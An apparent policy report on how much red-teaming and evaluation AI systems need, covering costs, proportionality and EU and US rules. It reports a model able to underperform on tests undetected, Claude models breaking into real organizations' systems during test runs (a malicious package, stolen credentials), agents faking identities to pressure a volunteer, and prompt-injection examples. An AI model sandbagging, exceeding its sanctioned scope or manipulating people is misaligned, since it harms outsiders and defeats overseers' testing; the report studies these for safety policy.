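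The model's abilities may also be unknown. Schuett and colleagues warn that such models may have unexpected dangerous capabilities that are hard to detect, and consider red-teaming particularly well suited to finding them. Microsoft told NIST that it red-teams when identifying risks, partly to discover harms it didn't know about, and then chooses metrics for the harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise judges red-teaming better than fixed tests at revealing a wide range of risks from these models, but cautions that many harms may still go undetected.

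The argument for reserving red-teaming for high-stakes systems is circular for general-purpose models, because a developer may have to red-team a model to find out whether the stakes are high.

One way to identify high-stakes systems is to use a proxy that people can check without testing the model. Training compute is the obvious candidate because the developer knows it before anyone prompts the model. Schuett and colleagues call it a good but imperfect proxy. It can give a rough idea of how capable a model is, but it can't show whether someone has connected the model to a mailbox.

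Another way to avoid this circularity would be to give every new general-purpose model a short red-teaming exercise, then a longer one if the first found anything serious. But red-teaming would then no longer be reserved for high-stakes systems, since some of it would happen before anyone knew the stakes. A short exercise that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, as Anthropic's public demo showed when its classifiers held for five days and failed on the sixth.

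The problem is smaller for companies that rent a model. The shop doesn't have to investigate whether the model could help someone build a weapon if the supplier has already done so. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked NIST to say how far companies can rely on their vendors' red-teaming. The shop can hardly rely on it at all for the refund trick, because the danger comes from connecting the model to the shop's payments, and the supplier has never seen that connection.

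### Five variables in place of one scale

A single scale of stakes runs together several things that call for different tests. A company could ask about them separately:

- Is there an adversary? If someone would gain by making the system fail, the company should red-team it. If nobody would, it should usually spend the money on measurement first.
- How severe is the worst plausible harm? Severity determines how much testing is worthwhile, but not which kind.
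- How far does the harm reach? A rare failure in a product with millions of users can still hurt many people. CDT warns, however, that ranking risks mainly by the number of people affected leads to neglect of harms to marginalized groups, so a company should also look at who they are.
- What tools and data can the system use? Each new permission gives an attacker more to steal or misuse, and is a reason to test again.
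- Can anyone undo the harm? The shop can correct a wrong charge, but it can't recall a leaked email. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that developers can't repair weaknesses in an open model once they have released it, so they have to do their testing beforehand.

The table gives rough answers for the cases above.

| System | Adversary | Worst plausible harm | Reach | Tools and data | Can anyone undo it? |
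|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund assistant | Dishonest customers | Lost money, leaked orders | The shop and its customers | Payments and order records | The money, mostly; not the leaks |
| Writing tool, pasted text only | Hardly any | An embarrassing email | One recipient at a time | Only the pasted text | Usually, with an apology |
| Writing tool with a mailbox | Anyone who can send an email | Stolen correspondence | Everyone who has written to the clerk | All stored mail | No |
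| Sepsis alarm | None at present | Death | Every patient it monitors | Patient records | Often not |
| General chatbot that children use | Some users, but not the most vulnerable | Death | Possibly millions of children | Depends on the product | Often not |

On a single scale, the sepsis alarm would rank far above the writing tool with a mailbox because its failures are more severe. The red team would then be assigned to the alarm, even though the tool is the one that strangers have a reason to attack.

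The variables don't combine into a score, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that before an exercise, red teams quantify the value of what a system protects and the likelihood that someone will exploit it. The shop could make rough estimates in an hour. It would probably conclude that its refund assistant needs a date check, a few afternoons of attacks by clerks and an automated attacker, and another review whenever someone proposes giving it a new permission.

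## How much testing is worth its cost

An afternoon of attacks by the shop's own clerks is cheap. The shop could then hire specialists for $50,000, and then a second team to look for whatever the first missed. At some point another test will cost more than it is worth.

### A rule for one more test

A test is worth buying if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

q × d × r × L > C

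Here q is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that the test finds the flaw if it exists. L is the expected loss if the flaw stays, r is the share of that loss that a fix would avert, and C is the cost of the test.

Suppose q is 0.2, r is 0.8, and d is 0.5 for a $50,000 exercise by specialists and 0.3 for a $1,000 automated scan. These figures are invented. The table shows the expected return on each test before subtracting its cost.

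| Test | If the loss is $50,000 | If the loss is $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, $50,000 | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Scan, $1,000 | $2,400 | $240,000 |

The scan is worth buying in both cases, but the exercise is worth buying only in the second. Nobody knows q in advance, but a rough guess may be enough, because when $5 million is at stake, the exercise pays for itself if q is above 2.5%.

Only flaws that the company would otherwise have missed should count toward d. If the shop's standard quality tests would already have caught two-thirds of what the scan finds, the scan's d falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Its return on a $50,000 loss is then $800, less than it costs. Likewise, if half of a red team's report is wrong deadlines that a sample of customer chats would have turned up, the shop has paid specialist rates for ordinary quality testing.

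A second red team also adds less than the first. If the first team finds nothing, the chance that a serious flaw exists falls from 20% to about 11% (0.1 divided by 0.9). With $5 million at stake, the first exercise returns $400,000, the second $222,000, the third $118,000, the fourth $61,000 and the fifth $31,000. The company should stop after four clean exercises. This assumes that each new team has an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw. Teams that try the same attacks as earlier teams add less, so the company should probably stop sooner.

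The value of r depends on whether and how the problem is fixed after the test. A date check in the payment code might avert nearly all the loss from late refunds, while a warning in the assistant's instructions might avert half. If the release date leaves no time for repairs, r is zero and the test averts no loss, however good it is.

### What testers and developers have paid

Public figures on red-teaming costs are patchy, and many cover only prizes. For the two-month exercise on its first constitutional classifiers, Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak and paid out $95,000 in total. Its mean estimate of the testers' total effort is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), so they earned about $20 an hour on average. That rate is low for security work, probably because a bounty pays for results and many participants found little.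 The $95,000 excludes staff time and computing.

Finding flaws gets more expensive as a system improves. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in a later exercise on the successor system, which Anthropic estimated took 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $35,000. Experts working outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks it had missed in an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

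Contests can be much cheaper per attack. The prizes in Gray Swan's 2025 contest came to less than $3 for each successful attack. Many of those attacks probably exploited the same weaknesses, so the cost per distinct flaw was higher.

*APort Vault* (2026) describes a smaller contest that closely resembled the shop's own problem. People tried to talk a payment agent at a simulated bank into sending money to a forbidden recipient. The organizers offered $6,500 in prizes, including $5,000 for breaking the hardest level, and collected 4,371 attacks. All 853 attacks on the hardest level failed, so nobody won the $5,000. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.35% per attempt, if the attempts were independent. The organizers paid at most $1,500 in prizes for this evidence, plus the cost of building and running the simulated bank.

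Automated attacks vary even more in cost. *AgenticRed* (2026), which presents a program that searches for better ways to attack models, estimates that one five-day search costs $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for 360 hours of graphics-processor time. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 processor hours looking for universal jailbreaks. At the hourly cost of the AgenticRed search, this would cost between $1 million and $2 million, though OpenAI used different chips and its actual costs may be quite different.

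Standard testing can be expensive. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Another found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how developers had set up the agent. Cost also depends on the model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that a set of cybersecurity tasks cost $197 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices.

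### Suitability, necessity and balance

A regulator that requires a test has to justify imposing the cost on someone else. Under EU law, the requirement must be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) works out what that could mean for tests of the most advanced general-purpose models. About half of the contributors work at the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) says that the paper does not represent the Office's views. To be proportionate, a required test has to pass three legal steps.

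The first is suitability, which means that the test must provide enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

- The test is realistic if it reflects the conditions of actual use, such as incomplete information and human error.
- It is sensitive if it can detect meaningful changes in performance. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't.
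- It is specific if it measures something that matters to the harm, such as a skill an attacker would need.
- It is rigorous if it is valid and reliable by the standards of measurement science.

A test can meet each criterion to varying degrees, so someone still has to decide how much is enough in each case.

The second step is to check whether the test is necessary. A test is unnecessary if another test is at least as effective and less of a burden. Burden includes the money, time and computing needed to develop and run the test, and how far it intrudes on the company, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of a model.

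Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a graph of effectiveness against burden. Each testing method is a curve, because testers can usually get more information from it by spending more, such as on a larger sample. The necessary tests lie on the frontier, meaning that no other test beats them on both measures. Suppose a consultant offers the shop a fixed list of attacks that costs $6,000 and finds 25% of serious flaws. The $1,000 scan finds 30%, so the list is off the frontier and a regulator shouldn't require it. The scan and the $50,000 exercise both stay on the frontier because the scan is cheaper and the exercise is more effective.

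The third step, balancing, is to choose a point on the frontier where the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information. The shop can use the expected-value rule to make this comparison in dollars. Choosing the exercise instead of the scan costs another $49,000 and raises d by 0.2, which is worth paying for only if the loss at stake is above about $1.5 million. Regulators rarely have such figures. Mougan and colleagues would have them consider the latest estimate of the model's risk, the confidence in that estimate, the size of the company, and how far its constraints are self-imposed. For example, a developer that leaves one week for testing before a launch date it chose itself has a weak case for a lighter test.

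Testers can decide how much testing is worth its cost as they go. They can begin with cheap screening, such as multiple-choice questions, and stop if the model clearly fails, because a model that can't do a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. If the results are inconclusive or suggest danger, they move on to longer and more realistic tasks until they are confident enough in the risk estimate.

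Mougan and colleagues apply this to the case of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests.

| Test | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to code with planted flaws, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger | Low, because it is self-contained |
| BountyBench | Resembles experts' working conditions and covers more stages of an attack | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
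| CyberGym | Covers more flaws of more kinds, from discovery to exploitation, with better statistics | Apparently the highest |

They consider all three suitable for this scenario, although none covers every kind of cyberattack. Each is on the frontier because it reaches some level of effectiveness more cheaply than the other two. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first, then one of the others if there were signs of higher risk. But the case study contains no costs or scores, so it explains the reasoning without showing that regulators could draw the frontier for a real model.

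Mougan and colleagues write that nobody has determined how much information makes a test suitable, or how to tell whether two tests are equally effective when one is more realistic and the other more precise. Researchers also need to find ways to make tests cheaper and less intrusive without losing information. When the evidence doesn't settle which test to use, the choice is a value judgment. As a start, they ask test developers to publish how burdensome and effective their tests are compared with the alternatives.

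Cheap screening also depends on the model performing as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed the model to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected. A low score on a cheap test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested, although the result doesn't show that the model would underperform unprompted.

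Testers have some reason to stop when a model fails an easy test of its abilities. They have much less reason to stop red-teaming when an easy attack fails, because a harder one may still work. The shop should still try cheap attacks first, since a successful one would reveal a flaw it can fix before paying specialists. But if the stakes are high, it should bring in the specialists even if the clerks' attacks fail.

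### Tests that harmed outsiders

The costs so far fall on whoever runs the test. In 2026 several cybersecurity tests harmed people who had nothing to do with them.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them with it. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in released products, because the aim was to measure their full abilities.

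Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had described the first three. In one, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

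The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed it, so the company widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

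The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident that July, after deliberately giving the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for an open-source project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. It had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

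The expected-value rule can include such accidents if C covers the expected harm to everyone. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a break-in at a real organization. If each of those six runs did $1 million of damage, an invented figure, the damage would average about $43 across all runs. A company that counted only its computing bill would run too many of these tests or spend too little on isolating them.

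These accidents expose a gap in the proportionality framework. Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic, which counts in its favor under suitability. But Mougan and colleagues list only burdens on the company and its users, and leave out harm to strangers whose systems a test might damage. A regulator that followed the list literally could prefer the more dangerous of two tests. Anthropic and AISI now plan tighter controls and closer monitoring, which will make each test more expensive but are probably worth it.

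The incidents also had some value as tests, because they revealed misalignment more severe than Anthropic had found in its audits before release. But the people whose systems the models broke into had not agreed to take part, and safer tests might have revealed the same thing.

### Small developers and large losses

Red-teaming is hardest for small companies to afford. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's form of external red-teaming takes a lot of time and money, and that organizations with fewer resources may not be able to do it at scale. Hugging Face similarly says that the rising cost of benchmarks is changing who can evaluate AI at all. If only the largest developers can afford to test, they will have the most influence over what counts as a good result.

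Estimates of what the EU's AI Act would cost small firms differ widely. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it expected compliance to cost a supplier €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that a small company could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that this figure assumed the company had to build a quality management system from scratch, and that many companies already have one. All these estimates predate the final law and cover documentation and oversight as well as testing, so they are a poor guide to the price of a red team.

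Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden of testing against a company's size. This is fair to small firms but can be unfair to their customers, because a leaked order history harms them just as much whether the shop has ten employees or ten thousand. A small company with risky software may need help paying for a test more than it needs an exemption from testing.

A company that follows this rule can test too little when outsiders bear most of the loss. Suppose that, in the example of the $50,000 exercise and the $5 million loss, the company would pay only a tenth of the loss and its customers would bear the rest. The company's expected return is then $40,000, which is less than the price of the exercise, so it will sensibly refuse to buy it, even though the return to everyone together is $400,000. A legal requirement to test could correct this, and so could requiring the company to compensate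 its customers in full. Compensation has the advantage of letting the company choose the cheapest effective test, but it fails if customers can't trace the harm to the company or if the loss is larger than the company could pay.

Extreme losses also make the rule unreliable. Suppose a flaw would usually cost $50,000 but has a 1% chance of costing $500 million. The expected loss is about $5 million, nearly all of it from the rare disaster, and the exercise returns about $404,000. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead, the return falls to about $44,000 and the exercise is no longer worth its price. No test the company could afford would distinguish 1% from 0.1%, so it has to guess the probability when deciding whether to run the exercise.

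One response is to keep testing until the risk estimate is reliable enough. Mougan and colleagues argue that this precautionary approach should carry considerable weight, partly because precaution is a principle of EU law. That is reasonable when the worst case is an irreversible disaster. But "reliable enough" has no agreed meaning, and a cautious regulator could always ask for one more test. Precaution also applies to the tests themselves, as the break-ins showed. If a test could damage strangers' computers, its organizers should have to show that it is contained before anyone requires them to run it.

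It can also be worth paying for expensive tests early. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. Those capabilities soon become much cheaper to run, so more people can use them. Waiting for the price to fall saves money on testing but leaves less time to prepare for wider use. This argument is strong for the most capable new models but barely applies to a shop's refund assistant, which uses abilities that others have already studied.

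### Reusing, automating and sharing tests

A company can get more from an expensive exercise by turning its findings into regression tests. After red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI developed further tests of whether one model could encrypt a message for another to read. *APort Vault* instead replays the attacks recorded in its contest with the bank's authorization layer removed, to see how much that layer had contributed.

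Stored attacks become less useful over time, though. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, but it has retired two older sets of prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. It therefore also runs new automated attacks, including some from attacking programs that it didn't use in training. In the rule's terms, a regression test has a high d for the old flaw and costs almost nothing to run, but q is only the chance that the old flaw has come back.

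Anthropic has also turned its accidents into tests. One test replicates a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that had no legitimate solution. In this test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replica.

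Automation makes each attempt cheaper, but it may not reduce total spending. A developer that can run a thousand attacks for what ten used to cost may decide to run a million, as OpenAI's 700,000 processor hours suggest. Ahmad and colleagues think the main benefit is freeing people for the work where they add most. At the shop, an overnight search could try hundreds of false identities, and the fraud investigator could then spend an hour on the three that came closest to working.

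Companies can also share the cost of testing, as the sponsors of the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* did. Microsoft has set up an alliance with universities and regional experts. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents this alliance as a way to identify emerging risks.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three public red-teaming exercises that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized with public bodies in late 2024. The first, with NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel assistant to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organizers drew on the 30 best performers for the second exercise, held at a security conference, where participants attacked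 systems submitted by four developers. The third, with Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that such exercises give small and medium-sized companies red-teaming they might not manage alone. They don't report what the exercises cost or how much any company saved. Still, the idea suits companies that can let strangers attack a copy of their product. The shop could take part with invented orders and a copy of its payment code.

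Sharing the cost can make an exercise worth buying under the rule. The $50,000 exercise returned only $4,000 to a shop with $50,000 at stake, but if twenty such shops use the same refund software and split the bill, each pays $2,500 for the same $4,000 return. The shared exercise covers only flaws in the software they have in common, so each shop still has to check its own returns policy and order records.

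## Where laws and standards require each kind of testing

The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for only one class of AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sell systems for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, must measure how well those systems work and make them resistant to attack, but no article explicitly requires the companies to attack their own systems. The main American rules require some measurement and a lot of published plans, but hardly any red-teaming.

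### Models and uses in the EU AI Act

Three articles contain the Act's main testing duties.

| | Article 9 | Article 15 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Requires | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing |
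| Names adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |

Article 9 of the EU AI Act largely describes standard quality testing. A provider, usually the company that develops the system, must test it before putting it on the market. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and the provider must define the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance. For example, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants might decide that the program may reject at most 5% of the men and 5% of the women an experienced recruiter would interview.

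The Act doesn't set the thresholds itself. Providers have to decide which errors matter most, which data are representative and how many errors are acceptable, and those decisions also determine who is harmed. Article 15 requires providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but a declared figure can still mislead, as Epic's did for its sepsis alarm.

Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change the systems' outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err. For example, an applicant might add a line of white text to his CV instructing a screening program to rank him first. The article doesn't specify how the provider should check whether such an attack would work.

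Article 9 partly fills this gap by requiring testing to ensure that a system meets every requirement in its section of the Act, including those in Article 15. Providers must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Together, the two articles seem to require at least some tests with hostile inputs, but they don't clearly require adaptive attacks. A provider could therefore argue that testing against a static list of known tricks was enough. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks showed that passing such a test is weak evidence of resistance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

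The duty is clearer for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, emphasizes evaluation before a model's first release and allows either independent testers or the developer's own staff to do it, although Spring and Bawa's definition of red-teaming would exclude the developer's staff.

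According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can fall into this class because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models. The compute threshold may soon be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice on safety assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

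The Act therefore only partly supports reserving red-teaming for high-stakes systems. It limits the explicit duty to red-team to a small class of models, chosen mainly by what they can do, while the high-risk category depends mainly on use. This arrangement suits the sepsis alarm much better than the writing tool with access to a mailbox. That tool is probably not high-risk in law, and the developer of the underlying model may have a duty to red-team the model but has never seen the clerk's mail.

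In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann uses the principles of precaution and proportionality to explain the Act's pre-release controls. These controls don't apply to most AI systems. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The shop would have to tell customers that they were talking to an AI, but the Act would not require it to test the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation might, because it requires companies, as appropriate to the risk, to have a process for regularly testing the security of the personal data they handle. This requirement covers the order records, whether someone tries to read them by attacking the website or by talking to the assistant.

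### Lighter tests under the Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that neither follows it nor meets an official European standard must show that it complies in another adequate way. CSET called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

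The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, sets out two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full technical standards. If the results suggest more danger, the developer broadens the assessment or does a full one. Either way, the developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market, but can reuse earlier work that is still valid.

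Even in a full assessment, red-teaming is only one of the suggested methods, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something harmful. But other provisions make red-teaming hard to avoid. Developers must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behavior. If they rely on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, they must test those safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking. They must also draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the criminals in their risk scenarios could. A developer that ran only a fixed set of questions would probably not meet these conditions.

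Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and testers should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These provisions could prevent a developer from commissioning a red team two days before launch and then reporting that it found no problems.

Independent outsiders must evaluate the model too, with two exceptions. One applies if the developer searches early and still can't find qualified evaluators. The other applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

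- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk in question.
- The model scores no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from differences too small to matter.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in the safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The exception sensibly avoids repeated work when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. The third condition is its weak point, because a developer may not know that the safeguards have got worse until somebody attacks them, and capability benchmarks won't detect the change. The developer must still run its own evaluations, which could reveal the problem, but the exception removes the requirement to use outside evaluators, who are the most likely to look for it with fresh eyes.

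The Code also protects some outside testers. After release, developers that follow it give independent evaluators free access to certain models and promise not to retaliate against those who meet conditions such as not misusing customers' data. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These terms cover only evaluators the developer has selected, so a stranger who found a way to extract secrets from the shop's assistant could not rely on them.

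The Code also uses "red-teaming" to mean testing a developer's security. To protect unreleased models from theft, developers should have people try to break into their networks and buildings. Even when done well, this testing doesn't show whether a model helps people make weapons.

### Deadlines after the Digital Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

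| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Testing for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Testing of high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay was mainly due to late technical standards. National authorities had also been slow to set up the bodies that will oversee the rules and assess systems. The Commission could begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For now, the AI Act requires developers to red-team their most capable models but doesn't yet require the maker of a hiring program to measure the program's errors.

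A system already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules take effect won't have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore keep using an old sepsis alarm that had never met the Act's testing rules, although medical device law would still apply.

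The Omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2, 2026, that makes attack testing hard to avoid for some products outside the systemic-risk class. The ban covers AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. According to the Omnibus's explanatory notes, adequate safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

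The ban doesn't explicitly require red-teaming, but a company with a small image generator will struggle to show that its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them without trying some. The duty arises from one foreseeable harm, regardless of how much compute was used in training, so it suits image generators better than a rating based on their everyday use.

Testing whether an AI system can produce child sexual abuse material is legally risky, because a successful attack may produce material that is a crime to possess. According to the EU's notes, the ban on such material shouldn't prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance. But that exception depends on a defense under national law, so a company would need legal advice before it started testing.

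### Federal and state rules in the United States

American rules have moved from reporting red-team results toward publishing plans.

| Rule | Applies to | Red-teaming | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers of the most powerful models | Had to report results | Reports on training and security |
| Memo M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Not required by name | Testing before use, then monitoring |
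| Executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Not required | None; developers may give the government early access |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers of frontier models | Not required by name | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Not required by name | Published framework, incident reports |
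| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Not required by name | Published framework; independent audits from 2028 |

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, came closest to a national red-teaming rule. It required companies to report red-teaming results for models above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁶ operations for most models, which is ten times the EU's threshold. The order did not set a minimum amount of red-teaming, so a company could in principle have complied by reporting the results of weak testing.

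Federal agencies still have to test some of the AI they use. In 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It replaced OMB's Biden-era memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had set minimum practices for uses affecting people's rights and safety.

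The National Law Review quotes the new definition, under which AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, to identify its risks and benefits. If it doesn't perform well enough, they must have a plan to stop using it until they fix the problem. If they can't adequately reduce the risk, they must stop using it altogether.

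Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* explains that the tests should simulate expected real-world outcomes, and that AI for diagnosing patients or assessing their risks is presumed to be high-impact. A sepsis alarm in a federal veterans' hospital would therefore need testing on patients like those the hospital treats. Like the EU, the US government mainly requires measurement for high-risk uses. Agencies may also red-team under the memo, and they should if people have a reason to cheat the system, as they might with a program that decides on benefits.

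For the most capable models, the government now relies on an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a period in which the government can examine models before release. The benchmarks measure how good a model is at cyberattacks and determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". They are closer to capability elicitation than to red-teaming.

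Developers can choose whether to take part in the government review set up by President Trump's executive order on AI models. Those that do give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the president put off signing that version after industry objections. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

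The government's other powers may make the arrangement less voluntary than it looks. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system. A developer that saw this may well let the government test its next model, but no published rule specifies which tests it must pass.

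#### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must also cover their use of outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved.

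The law lets a developer choose its tests but can penalize it for failing to follow its own framework. If a company promises 1,000 hours of red-teaming before each release, it can't quietly stop at 200. This gives published promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, since a promise of "appropriate adversarial testing" leaves much more room than a specific number of hours.

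New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor can check whether a developer did the red-teaming it promised, but this check is not itself red-teaming.

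Texas encourages testing through a general AI law in force since January 2026, which gives a company a defense against some penalties if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The law could apply to far more companies than the frontier laws do, because it doesn't depend on revenue or compute. The burden is also fairly light, since a company that never tests just doesn't get the defense.

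These state laws could change. In June 2026, Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Graded testing in banking and security certification

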